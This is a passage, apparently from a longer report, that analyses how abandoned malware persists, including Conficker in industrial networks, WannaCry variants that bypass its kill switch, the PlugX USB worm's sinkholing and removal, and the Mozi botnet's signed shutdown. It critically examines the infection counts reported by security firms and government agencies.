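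HKCERT in Hong Kong has published figures for much longer. It reports the highest number of Conficker addresses seen on any one day in each quarter. *Hong Kong Security Watch Report Q1 2014* (2014) lists 2,921, *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* (2024) lists 203, and *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024), which covers the third quarter of 2024, lists 130. The table compares these counts with what 2,921 would have fallen to at the two rates from the study, which did not include Hong Kong.

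| Quarter | Counted in Hong Kong | Predicted at the median rate | Predicted at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2014 | 2,921 | (start) | (start) |
| Q1 2019 | 565 | 281 | 796 |
| Q1 2024 | 203 | 27 | 217 |
| Q3 2024 | 130 | 21 | 191 |

Over the ten years to early 2024, the count fell by an average of 23% a year, almost exactly the slow rate. The evidence that the decline slowed during that time is weak. The count fell by an average of 28% a year between 2014 and 2019 and 18% a year over the next five years, but ending the second period two quarters later raises its average to 23%.

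The match with the slow rate may also be partly luck. HKCERT changed its data sources during the decade and warns against comparing its figures directly. A single quarter can also be misleading. In early 2024, HKCERT's count for Sality, another old botnet, jumped from about 18 to 314 in three months. The series does support the claim that Conficker was still present in Hong Kong a decade later, at well under a tenth of its 2014 level but several times what the median rate would predict.

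### The conflicting figures for 2017

Two reports of the same research by the security company Trend Micro give very different antivirus figures for Conficker. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* said that Conficker had made over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017, which would mean that it had barely declined. Dark Reading's *Conficker* gave about 330,000 detections for the year so far.

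The lower figure, 330,000, is the right one for 2017. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* reports 2,564,618 detections four years after the worm's 2008 peak, which is 2012. For 2016 and 2017 it reports only that detections stayed above 20,000 a month. A total of 330,000 would be about 30,000 a month, which fits, while 2.5 million would be more than 200,000 a month. The figures count detections by Trend Micro's software, which had blocked the worm, so CyberScoop was also wrong to call them successful infections.

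Even the correct figures do not follow the sinkhole curve. Dark Reading reported about 290,000 detections in 2015 and 300,000 in 2016, a slight rise over three years in which the median rate would have cut the number by more than half. As with Slammer, repeated attempts by a few machines could have kept the number up while the botnet shrank. In eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*, Sean Sullivan, a security adviser who had once worked in IT support, described such a case. He had traced a law firm's failing internet phone calls to old XP machines with Conficker on the same network. "One infected machine will bang on all the others," he said.

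The detections are more useful for showing where the worm survived. Government, manufacturing and healthcare accounted for 34% of detections of the most common version in 2016 and 41% in 2017. Most of Trend Micro's detections were on machines running Windows XP, Windows 2000 or Windows Server 2003.

### Infected machines that sinkholes cannot count

By 2026 the clearest evidence that Conficker was still spreading came from factories and other industrial sites. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, draw on their work at Dragos, a company that responds to security incidents at such sites. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) They report that Conficker still infects unpatched machines through the flaw it used in 2008, though nobody controls it. They do not estimate how many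 machines are infected worldwide.

Many of these machines would never appear in a sinkhole's logs. Industrial networks typically stop their computers from connecting directly to the internet, so the worm cannot reach the domain names it generates, but it can still spread inside the network. The Hong Kong counts and the projections from 2014 therefore leave out many of the places where Conficker has the best chance of lasting.

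The owners often can't replace an infected machine, patch it or run antivirus software on it, as an office would. A control system installed in 2003 may still run Windows XP because replacing it would mean a long shutdown, new safety checks and perhaps millions of dollars. Even where a patch exists, the equipment's manufacturer may not have approved it, and the plant may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year. Current antivirus programs do not run on the oldest machines. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by one of the two Dragos authors, says that companies commonly find between 10 and 70 different worms when they first install monitoring on an industrial network.

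Conficker can reach networks that are cut off from the internet, because technicians carry USB drives and laptops from site to site. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) covers one such infection, found in 2016 at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. Carhart and Hoff say the worm arrived there on removable media. They have also seen contractors' devices reinfect networks that had been cleaned but not patched.

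Some owners leave the worm alone because it appears to do nothing. Carhart and Hoff advise against assuming this is safe, because the worm uses memory and network capacity that old equipment can barely spare, and they have handled cases in which similar old malware led to operational disruptions. But they also warn that a badly planned cleanup can do more harm than the infection, which gives plant managers a real reason to delay it.

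## WannaCry: how altered copies replaced the original

Conficker's numbers fell for years while its last version stayed the same. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on Windows machines around the world in May 2017, was outlasted by copies that someone had altered. By late 2018 the original had almost stopped spreading, but the altered copies were still setting off millions of antivirus alerts. They could spread but no longer encrypt anything.

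### The worm and its kill switch

*WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's 2019 study for the security company Sophos, describes three parts of WannaCry. The first part spread the worm. Like Conficker, it attacked a flaw in Windows file sharing, which let the worm copy itself to another machine and run there without anyone's help. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, two months before the outbreak. The second part tried to connect to a long, random-looking domain name that nobody had registered each time the worm started, and the worm exited if the connection succeeded. The third part encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. The encryption program was packed in a ZIP archive inside the worm's file, and the worm had to unpack it before it could do any damage.

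Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, registered the domain on the afternoon of 12 May. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such names over the previous year to track botnets. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he learned what the domain did. A colleague first misread the code and told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine, and nothing happened. He then blocked the machine from reaching the domain and ran the worm again, and this time it encrypted the machine.

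Nobody has established why the authors included the check. They may have wanted a way to stop the worm. Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even one to a domain that does not exist. A reply from an unregistered domain would therefore suggest the worm was in a sandbox. The botnet Necurs used a safer version of this trick, with five random names instead of one fixed one. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither explanation satisfactory, because it was common knowledge that someone would quickly register the name.

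Estimates of how far the worm had spread by then differ widely. Mackenzie says over 200,000 computers, while Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, told the US Congress that the worm may have affected one to two million systems before the kill switch took effect.

### What the registration left in place

Registering the domain did not remove the worm from any machine or fix the flaw that let it in. On machines infected before the registration, the worm still ran at every restart, contacted the domain and exited. Other infected machines could still break into an unpatched machine and run the worm there, and the domain check stopped it only after the break-in had succeeded. Patching a machine blocked new attacks, but it did not remove an existing copy of the worm or stop that copy from attacking others.

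Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published 17 days after the outbreak, reported that about 727,000 addresses had contacted the domain in roughly two weeks. The company believed most contacts by then came from unpatched machines the worm had just broken into, often not for the first time. It estimated that the kill switch had cut short 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Many owners probably did not know, because nothing visible happened on their machines.

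Machines at one organisation first contacted the kill-switch domain on 18 May, six days after it was registered. A week later they had contacted it close to 150,000 times, and Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 machines were involved. It is not obvious how the worm could have spread there if the kill switch was working. A copy could attack other machines only if it could not reach the domain when it started, or if someone had disabled its check. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewalls and internet providers had blocked the domain for a time. Blocking an address that malware contacts is normally sensible, but here it put machines at greater risk.

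WannaCry was nearly orphaned by then. Kryptos Logic thought its authors had "all but abandoned" the attack. The United States declared North Korea responsible in December 2017, as Kryptos Logic noted in a follow-up that month. In 2019 Mackenzie still saw occasional ransom payments arriving at the Bitcoin addresses written into the worm, but the attackers were not monitoring the payments or helping victims recover their files.

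### What Sophos found

In late 2018 Sophos's antivirus software was still blocking WannaCry millions of times, even though the domain was up and nobody seemed to be reporting newly encrypted files. To explain this, Mackenzie examined 5,140,172 detections from the last three months of the year. In each case, an infected machine had placed the worm's file on a protected computer, and Sophos's software had removed it.

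The original WannaCry does not change as it spreads, so all the detections should have been of the same file. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files. The original appeared only 40 times, few enough that people testing the worm could account for all of them. Ten of the altered files made up two-thirds of the detections, and the most common one made up 29%.

Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch. In about half, someone had deleted or changed the domain name, so the connection always failed and the worm kept running. In the rest, someone had changed the instructions around the check so that its result made no difference. All 2,725 also had a corrupt archive, which produced errors after only a few files had been extracted. Mackenzie ran the ten most common files and a random selection, and none encrypted anything.

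The most common file was almost as old as the outbreak. Someone uploaded it on 14 May 2017 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, and the security researcher Matt Suiche analysed it the same day. Posting as msuiche in *WannaCry* (2017), he reported that it had a corrupt archive and no kill switch but could still spread, and that none of Kaspersky's users had encountered it. He thought the corrupt archive was most likely a temporary mistake by the attackers, but a year and a half later the same file, with its archive still corrupt, was the most common version of WannaCry. It is unknown how the file got from VirusTotal to so many machines, or whether it was already spreading unnoticed when someone uploaded it.

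### Why the altered copies won

The altered copies had an advantage over the original because the registered domain did not stop them. On a network with working internet access, an original copy exited before attacking anything, so its reproduction number there was close to zero.

Some early altered copies lacked this advantage because their makers had changed the domain name but left the check working. Suiche registered one of the new domains on 14 May. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered another a day later, when machines were contacting that domain about once a second. Kryptos Logic pointed out that anyone seeking money or damage could just as easily have removed the check, and suspected that whoever released these copies intended researchers to find the new domains.

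The corrupt archive also helped the worm spread by keeping infections hidden. When WannaCry encrypts a machine, it displays a ransom note, so the owner notices at once and will probably disconnect or wipe the machine. A machine with a broken copy keeps working, and its owner has little reason to look for a worm. Suppose a machine infected with either version infects one new machine a week. If owners wipe encrypted machines after two days on average but take 20 weeks to find broken copies, the reproduction numbers are about 0.3 for the working version and 20 for the broken one. The working version dies out, while the broken one spreads until it runs short of vulnerable machines. The Witty worm had a similar handicap to the working version because it destroyed data on the machines it infected.

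The broken copies also kept the damaging version off the machines they infected, because WannaCry checks whether a machine already has the worm before attacking it and moves on if it does. Mackenzie compared this to a vaccine, though an undesirable one, since a machine that a broken copy can infect is also open to much worse malware. He did not measure how many machines the broken copies protected.

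The evidence that harmless copies beat harmful ones in a long competition is weaker than it looks. The three most common files, which made up half of all detections, contained the same corrupt archive, so they probably descend from one damaged copy. The 2,725 files therefore cannot count as 2,725 separate trials of whether harmlessness helps. It is also unclear whether anyone ever released a version with no kill switch and a working archive, which the broken copies would have had to beat. The registered domain is enough to explain why the original lost, while the corrupt archive may mainly explain why its replacements lasted so long.

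People apparently made the key edits to WannaCry, which contains nothing that rewrites its own code. Mackenzie concluded that someone had changed the finished program byte by byte with a hex editor rather than rebuilding it from source code, which suggests that the original authors were not responsible. Suiche had reached a similar view of the VirusTotal file, in which the instructions for exiting were still present but no longer had any effect. The corrupt archive may have been an accident. The altered copies that were hardest to stop and to notice then became common through selection.

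Much less is known about the 12,005 files that Sophos saw fewer than 100 times each. Together they produced about 1.2% of the detections, or around five apiece. Mackenzie could not obtain 9,756 of the 12,481 files, so he could not tell whether those had a working kill switch or a working archive. Some of the rare variants may be copies that were damaged by chance, since changing a single byte makes a file count as new. In other cases, a file infector on the same machine may have attached itself to the worm's file and travelled with it. The rare variants could include a version that both spreads freely and encrypts, but if so, it had not become common by the end of 2018.

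### Sixty million prevented encryptions

The original may have survived even though Sophos rarely saw it. A copy that reaches the domain exits without attacking anyone, so antivirus software on other machines has nothing to detect, but the sinkhole still logs the contact. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that 220,648 addresses contacted the domain about 2.7 million times on one day in December 2018. In an interview that Mackenzie quotes, Jamie Hankins of Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019.

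The figure of 60 million probably counts contacts with the domain, not machines. It equals two million a day, which is close to the December rate, and one machine can contact the domain many times in a month. Some of the contacts may not represent prevented encryptions. About half of the files Mackenzie examined seem to keep the domain name and change only how the program responds to the result of contacting it. These copies would presumably still contact the domain, but the reply would not stop them, and they could not encrypt anything anyway. Unless Kryptos Logic was able to separate them out, it prevented fewer than 60 million encryptions, possibly far fewer. Mackenzie inferred from the estimate only that thousands of computers potentially still had the original.

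Those machines depended on a single domain name. Someone has to keep renewing it and running a server behind it. In the first days after the domain was registered, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices, to flood the server with traffic, and more floods followed. Kryptos Logic kept the server online, and the internet company Cloudflare later took over the hosting.

Keeping the domain online does not protect a machine that cannot reach it. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports a warning from Hankins that an internet outage would be enough to revive the worm. If an office loses its internet connection but its internal network still works, an original copy that starts during the outage will encrypt its machine and attack the others in the building, as it would have before Hutchins registered the domain.

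For most malware, a lapsed domain cuts off the operator and orphans the infection, but if WannaCry's domain lapsed, the original could start spreading again. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* warned in 2019 that the harmful versions could suddenly become virulent if this happened. The size of a second outbreak is hard to predict, because many of the machines that were vulnerable in 2017 have presumably been patched or scrapped since, and broken copies may occupy some of the rest.

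### The TSMC shutdown

A WannaCry infection could be very expensive long after the outbreak, even if it encrypted nothing. On 3 August 2018 the worm got into the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. As Chen reported in the *Taipei Times*, staff had connected new manufacturing equipment to the company's private network without first scanning it for viruses. The equipment carried a variant of WannaCry, which spread to machines at other plants. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the worm had encrypted no data and the company had received no ransom demand.

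This fits the broken copies Sophos found later that year. If the factory network had no route to the internet, an original copy could not have reached the domain and would presumably have encrypted the machines.

TSMC (2018) announced on 5 August that about 80% of the affected equipment was working again and that it expected to restore the rest the next day. It estimated that the disruption would reduce the quarter's revenue by 3%, and soon lowered this estimate to 2%, or about $170 million. In its annual report, TSMC gave the final loss as NT$2,596 million, or $85 million. The $170 million was revenue the company expected to miss that quarter, much of which it hoped to recover when delayed shipments went out, while the $85 million was a cost.

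Microsoft's patch was almost 17 months old by then. Wei said that keeping all of the company's Windows 7 machines patched was difficult because it required equipment suppliers' cooperation and could be done only while production was stopped. Plant managers give much the same reasons for leaving Conficker in place. But WannaCry's victims tended to have newer machines than Conficker's. More than 97% of Sophos's detections during the original outbreak were on Windows 7. In Kryptos Logic's tests, the worm's network attack failed to infect Windows XP and often just crashed it.

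### WannaCry in 2026

Antivirus software was still finding WannaCry nine years after the outbreak. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that 5.87% of the users Kaspersky recorded as attacked by ransomware that quarter had encountered WannaCry. The Q2 edition gives 7.14%. In both quarters, WannaCry was the most common ransomware family Kaspersky named, although many detections had generic labels that could include a more common family.

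The increase is smaller than the percentages suggest. The first figure is a share of 77,319 users, or about 4,540 people, and the second is a share of 71,860, or about 5,130. The number of users who encountered WannaCry therefore rose by 13%, while its share rose by 22%, partly because the total fell. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Non-mobile statistics* reports a total of nearly 85,000 for that quarter, and the same 5,130 users would have been only 6% of it.

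Like other antivirus counts, these figures do not measure how many machines are infected. For some users, a scan may only have found an old copy on a USB stick or in a backup. The reports do not separate these cases from attacks by other machines, so the figures could stay high for some time after the worm had largely stopped spreading. The reports also do not list which versions users encountered. If broken copies are still as dominant as they were in 2018, most of these "ransomware attacks" could not have encrypted anything.

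Counts of blocked attacks depend on how many customers a security company has and where they are. The United States accounted for more than 22% of the WannaCry attacks that Sophos blocked in August 2019, but only 1.35% of contacts with the kill switch domain on a single day in December 2018. The two sources partly record different versions of the worm, but much of the gap probably reflects where Sophos sells its software. Sophos blocked 4.3 million attacks in August 2019, compared with an average of 1.7 million a month in late 2018. In its summary, Sophos called this a continuous rise, but Mackenzie cautioned that a growing customer base could be the reason.

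## The PlugX USB worm: an abandoned control server and its infected machines

Unlike WannaCry and Conficker, which spread mainly over networks, the PlugX worm travels on USB drives, so it can infect computers that are never online and can't be cleaned remotely. By September 2023 its operators had stopped responding to the infected machines. The machines kept contacting the same address, and whoever took it over could send commands to tens of thousands of them.

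### How a spying tool began to copy itself

PlugX lets an operator control someone else's Windows computer and steal files from it. Hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. According to The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024), several groups shared the program that builds new versions. Mustang Panda, a group that the US government says is paid by the Chinese state, uses PlugX and in 2020 added a component that copies it to USB drives.

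The group probably wanted documents from computers with no internet connection. A USB drive can carry the malware in and documents out. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos's analysis for Sophos, describes how the worm collects Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files of up to about 300 megabytes each, encrypts them and stores them in a hidden folder on the drive. The operators could presumably fetch the files once someone plugged the drive into an infected computer that was online.

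An infected drive appears to contain only the icon of another drive. The icon is a shortcut, and clicking it starts a genuine antivirus program that the worm has put on the drive. That program loads a malicious file stored beside it, which decrypts and runs PlugX. A window then opens with the owner's own files, which the worm had moved to a hidden folder, so everything looks normal. Meanwhile, PlugX copies itself to the computer and sets itself to start with Windows. It then checks every 30 seconds for another drive to infect, according to SecurityWeek. None of this requires an unpatched flaw, so even a fully updated computer can catch the worm, as with Mydoom.

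Nobody has reported that the worm checks whose computer it is on before infecting a drive. A drive from a government office could therefore infect an official's home computer, which would then infect every other drive the family used on it. Sophos first noticed the variant in Papua New Guinea in August 2022. By January 2023 it had also appeared in Ghana, about 10,000 miles away. It also infected computers in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

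The locations of the infected machines are weak evidence of whom the group meant to spy on. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infected addresses seen on one day in 2024. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia noticed that many of the affected countries had Chinese investments in ports and railways, and wondered whether the worm was meant to gather intelligence about those investments. But *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), which presents Sekoia's work, cautions that China invests everywhere and that the worm was already four years old. TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* reports that China itself was among the eight most affected countries. That is easier to explain by stray USB drives than by deliberate targeting.

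### An address for seven dollars

Every copy of this variant contacts the same IP address, which is written into its code. The operators of Torpig and Conficker could move to new domain names, but once the PlugX operators gave up their address, they had no obvious way to direct the infected machines to a new one.

Unit 42 had connected the control server's address with PlugX in 2019, before the 7 July 2020 compilation date of the worm's malicious component. Sophos published the address in March 2023. It is unclear when the server behind it stopped working, but Aimé and Meslay got no reply when they sent it a test message on 21 September 2023. They then acquired the address for $7, and about a thousand requests a second began to arrive. According to The Record, Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims.

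Sekoia thinks the operators probably abandoned the server because the worm had spread out of control and they could no longer manage so many machines. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a spying operation has little use for thousands of home computers. If the server was still working in March 2023, the Sophos report would have been another good reason to abandon it.

The new holder of the address could send commands to the infected machines as well as count them. PlugX encrypts its traffic with a key made of two parts. The first is in every copy of the malware, where any analyst can find it, and the server supplies the second, so whoever held the address had both. Unlike Conficker, PlugX does not check commands for a signature that only its operators could produce, so it would carry out a stranger's commands. Aimé and Meslay pointed out that anyone who could intercept the traffic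 on its way to the server could also send commands.

They concluded that a "dead" botnet may become active again, and said that the $7 method had worked in other cases too. Police seized the servers of Retadup, another old USB worm, in 2019, but Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that the worm is now spreading new malware.

### 2.5 million addresses or 100,000

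In six months the sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses from over 170 countries, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The daily figure is much closer to the number of infected machines, because a machine whose address changes is counted more than once over a long period, as happened with Torpig. Unlike Torpig, this worm doesn't send an identifier for each machine, so Sekoia could count only addresses.

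A rough calculation shows how both counts could come from the same machines. Suppose N infected machines are always online and each keeps an address for d days. Over T days they will use about N × (1 + T/d) addresses, the relation Böck and colleagues use to correct long counts. This matches both counts, 2.5 million addresses over 180 days and about 95,000 over one day, if N is about 82,000 and d is about six.

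The true number was probably higher than 82,000, because some machines were switched off on any given day, others caught or lost the worm during the six months, and shared routers would have hidden some. But 2.5 million addresses can come from far fewer machines. Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet". Sekoia nevertheless told The Hacker News that PlugX had affected several million victims, and SecurityWeek described the 2.5 million addresses as infected hosts.

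SecurityWeek also reported that the worm was still causing an average of 20,000 new infections a day. This figure is doubtful, because the sinkhole could not distinguish a newly infected machine from an old one with a new address. In the calculation above, 82,000 machines would produce about 13,500 new addresses a day without any new infections. At 20,000 a day, the worm would have infected 3.6 million machines in six months, more than the total number of addresses Sekoia saw. The worm was very probably still spreading, since infected machines keep copying it to USB drives, but nobody has published a reliable rate.

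### Two ways to remove it, and what both miss

PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. The server can send this command in a single reply, and the same reply works on every infected machine. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent, says the command removes the malware's files and the settings that start it with Windows. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

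This leaves any USB drives infected, which is a serious gap. A computer with this worm most likely caught it from a drive and will have infected other drives since. On each drive, the false icon is the obvious way to reach the hidden files, so an owner who doesn't know about the cleanup may reinfect the computer the next time they open a document from the drive.

Aimé and Meslay's other option was to send the machine a small removal program. It deletes PlugX from the computer and then looks for an infected drive. If one is plugged in, the program deletes the worm and the documents it has collected, and moves the owner's files back to where they were. But it runs only once, so it misses any infected drive that isn't plugged in at the time, and that drive can infect a computer months later. A program that stayed on the computer could clean each drive when it was plugged in, but the authorities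 would be leaving software on people's machines. Even the version that runs once is very intrusive, as Aimé and Meslay acknowledged, because it moves and deletes files on someone else's drive.

Neither method works on an offline machine, because it never contacts the server to receive a reply. The worm's designers wanted it to reach such machines, where it can survive even after every online machine has been cleaned. A USB drive can later spread it to other machines again. Aimé and Meslay concluded that this way of spreading made the worm "nearly unstoppable".

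An infected USB drive can easily get into a protected system. The Japanese army, for example, used infected drives on a classified system for nearly a year, until February 2025, according to CNA's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 日本自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺* (2026). 三村 (2026) reports in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* that the army later found personnel had brought in the drives without going through official purchasing. Nobody had scanned the drives for viruses, and the army could not trace where they came from. The malware may not have been PlugX, but PlugX could have entered the same way.

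### What the removals achieved

Sekoia asked national authorities to decide whether to disinfect machines in their own countries, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". It could have sent the deletion command to every infected machine, but that would have meant altering computers in more than 170 countries without permission. It built a website where each authority could select the networks or addresses to clean, and the sinkhole then sent the command when a machine in that selection made contact.

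The French-led operation began on 18 July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records and 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, but only ten went ahead. Most of the removals used the simpler self-delete command. Sekoia sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses. It was not surprised by the low number of addresses, because the participating countries were not the most infected and some had listed only certain networks.

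Sekoia sent an average of almost 11 payloads to each address, although one should be enough to clean a machine. Some addresses probably had many infected machines behind them. Some machines may also have caught the worm again from a USB drive, or failed to run the payload. The published totals do not separate these cases, so the 59,475 payloads sent are not a count of cleaned machines.

The United States ran its part of the operation under nine successive court warrants, the first issued in August 2024. American law allows a judge to issue a single warrant for damaged computers in five or more court districts, so the FBI did not have to apply in each one. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete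 Malware*.

Even if the US total and Sekoia's do not overlap, they add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the 90,000 to 100,000 addresses that contacted the sinkhole each day. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but changing addresses inflate that total too, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine in ten infected machines.

The FBI's account also suggests that more infected machines kept appearing. In mid-December 2024, after nearly four months of sending the command, the FBI reported "a consistent rate of disinfection" and said that numerous American computers still had the worm. If it had been working through a fixed set of machines that were online most days, it would have reached nearly all of them early on, and the daily number of disinfections would have dropped. Some of the later machines may have been computers that people seldom switch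 on, but others had probably just caught the worm from a drive. The affidavit does not give the daily numbers, which might have helped to show which was more common.

The number of remaining infections is uncertain. Senki's *PlugX Infections*, an undated page written after the French operation began, reports about 9,000 devices. That would be a fall of roughly 90% from early 2024, which would take about five years at Conficker's median rate of decline. The removals were too small to explain the fall. Senki does not state the period or countries its figure covers, so it may be a narrower count than the one from early 2024. There appears to be no dated public sinkhole count for 2025 or 2026.

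### An abandoned variant of a tool still in use

The FBI said in an affidavit of December 2024 that Mustang Panda was still deploying this version of PlugX, which the Justice Department said China had paid the group to develop. But Sekoia had found the worm's control server inactive more than a year earlier, and French police controlled the server by the time the FBI applied for the warrants.

Both accounts can be largely right, because the infections that Sekoia inherited were orphaned while Mustang Panda kept spying with newer versions of PlugX. The FBI lists European shipping companies among the group's targets in 2024. Recorded Future (2025) reports that RedDelta, its name for a group that overlaps with Mustang Panda, had used a customised PlugX against targets in Mongolia, Taiwan, Myanmar, Vietnam and Cambodia since July 2023.

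They may not have lost all access to the old machines either. A state-backed group might be able to intercept traffic to the server and reply in its place, although there is no public evidence that anyone did. Aimé and Meslay knew of three other servers used by versions of the worm, and in April 2024 they could not tell who, if anyone, was running them. One appeared to be running InetSim, a program researchers use to imitate internet services when they study malware, so another defender may already have taken it over. The other two could still have belonged to Mustang Panda.

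## Mozi and Andromeda: who takes over an abandoned botnet

Someone new can take over an abandoned botnet. Sekoia did this by paying $7 for the address that PlugX-infected machines contacted, but it used its control only to count and clean them. Chinese police arrested the authors behind Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders, in 2021, and two years later someone used the authors' signing key to switch off most of it. In 2022 suspected Russian spies registered expired domain names of Andromeda, an old criminal botnet, and used its remaining infections to find targets in Ukraine.

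### How Mozi passes on orders

Mozi appeared in September 2019. It infects internet-connected devices, such as home routers and security camera recorders, by guessing weak passwords or exploiting unpatched flaws. *A new botnet attack just mozied into town* (McMillen, Gao and DeBeck) attributes nearly 90% of the observed traffic from such devices between October 2019 and June 2020 to Mozi.

The botnet has no central server for the police to seize. Infected devices find one another through the public directory that BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, spreads across its users' computers. Each infected device keeps a list of 128 others and a copy of Mozi, which new victims download directly from it. The devices pass orders to one another in small configuration files.

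Without some protection, this design would be easy to hijack, because anyone can cheaply set up a computer that imitates an infected device. *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT*, published in December 2019 by 360 Netlab, a research team at the Chinese company Qihoo 360, explains how Mozi's creators prevented this. They signed each configuration file with private keys that only they held. Every copy of Mozi contains the two matching public keys, which can check a signature but not produce one. A device checks the file once before decrypting it and once afterwards, and carries out the order only if the signatures are valid.

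### The arrests in China

Chinese police arrested Mozi's authors in 2021. 360 Netlab, which had helped the investigation, reported the arrests. The authorities had not released names or details when The Record published *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* that autumn. 360 Netlab told The Record that Mozi had peaked at 160,000 infected systems a day in September 2020 and had infected more than 1.5 million devices over its lifetime, 830,000 of them in China.

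The arrests stopped new versions but not new infections. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* reported that infected devices were still infecting others every day. It expected the number of infected devices to fall gradually each week, but said Mozi might last a long time. Daniel Smith of the security company Radware also expected Mozi to die out slowly, as owners restarted, updated or replaced their devices. He compared it to Hoaxcalls, a botnet that kept infecting devices for months after its takedown in April 2020.

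### The signed update of 2023

Mozi was still large two years later, and then it collapsed within days. *Who killed Mozi?*, by the antivirus company ESET, dates the collapse to 8 August 2023 in India and 16 August in China. On 27 September, ESET found a command that seemed to explain it. Someone had sent the command eight times, each time telling the infected device to download and install an update.

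The update was a kill switch that stopped Mozi and replaced it on the device. The replacement set itself to start the same way Mozi had, but it had few of Mozi's abilities. It also turned off remote login and blocked several of the device's ports, which presumably made it harder for Mozi to get back in. ESET first saw the server hosting the update on 20 September, after both collapses, so the update's link to the events of August is an inference, though a reasonable one.

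The order was signed with the authors' private keys. A stranger could have imitated an infected device or re-sent an old order that the authors had signed, but could not have signed an order pointing to a new file. The sender therefore had the keys or help from someone who did. The update also closely resembled Mozi's original source code, which suggests that the sender had the code too.

ESET named two candidates, the authors and Chinese police who had forced the authors to cooperate. The arrests make the second explanation plausible because they gave the police a chance to obtain the keys, but they don't explain why anyone would have waited two years or started with India. The signature alone doesn't show who was responsible, because anyone with the keys could have produced it. That includes someone who had stolen or bought them, although there is no sign that anyone did.

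### What the update missed

Mozi remained active after the update. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*). They queried devices for their lists of other devices and recorded attacks on unused addresses. At the addresses that answered attackers' first contact, Mozi accounted for 80.8% of the sources that tried to break in but only 3% of the traffic.

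It is unclear how far the botnet had shrunk. Mohammed and colleagues compare their figure with an average of about 17,000 a day in 2022, which would mean Mozi had lost only a quarter of its devices. That fits poorly with the collapse ESET saw and with the 160,000 a day that 360 Netlab reported for 2020. The studies counted in different ways, which could account for much of the gap. Mozi may also have shrunk much further in late 2023, then regrown as devices lost the kill switch and caught the worm again. Only a continuous count from before the update to 2025 could separate these explanations.

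The evidence that Mozi is still spreading is much better. Each new infection gets its own identifier, and half of the identifiers that attacked the researchers' addresses were active for less than about ten and a half hours. The average was about two days. If 12,500 devices are infected at a time and each infection lasts two days, it would take about 6,000 new infections a day to keep that number steady. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers could see an infection only when it attacked one of their addresses, so they would have underestimated how long it lasted. Many of the new infections may also be on devices that had Mozi before and were reinfected after a restart. Even so, with such short infections, the number of infected devices could not have stayed level for months unless Mozi was constantly spreading.

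A few long-lived devices help to hold the network together. A device stays on the others' lists as long as it answers their checks, so one that is always online ends up on many lists. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that were active throughout the measurement, and 71% of the other devices had listed at least one of them. They could not tell what these 83 were. Some might be other researchers' monitoring computers, which would look much the same if they answered every check.

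Nobody appeared to be running the botnet. Five versions of Mozi and five configuration files were in circulation, and no new ones appeared. The newest flaw the researchers matched to Mozi's attacks has a catalogue number from 2022, the year after the arrests. Either someone updated the worm after the arrests, or Mozi was using the flaw before it had a number, as sometimes happens.

An orphaned infection can also grow in some places without anyone's help. In September 2025, the number of attacking addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or discontinued devices had come online there, because most of the new attacks used a flaw in an old Netgear router and Mozi itself had not changed.

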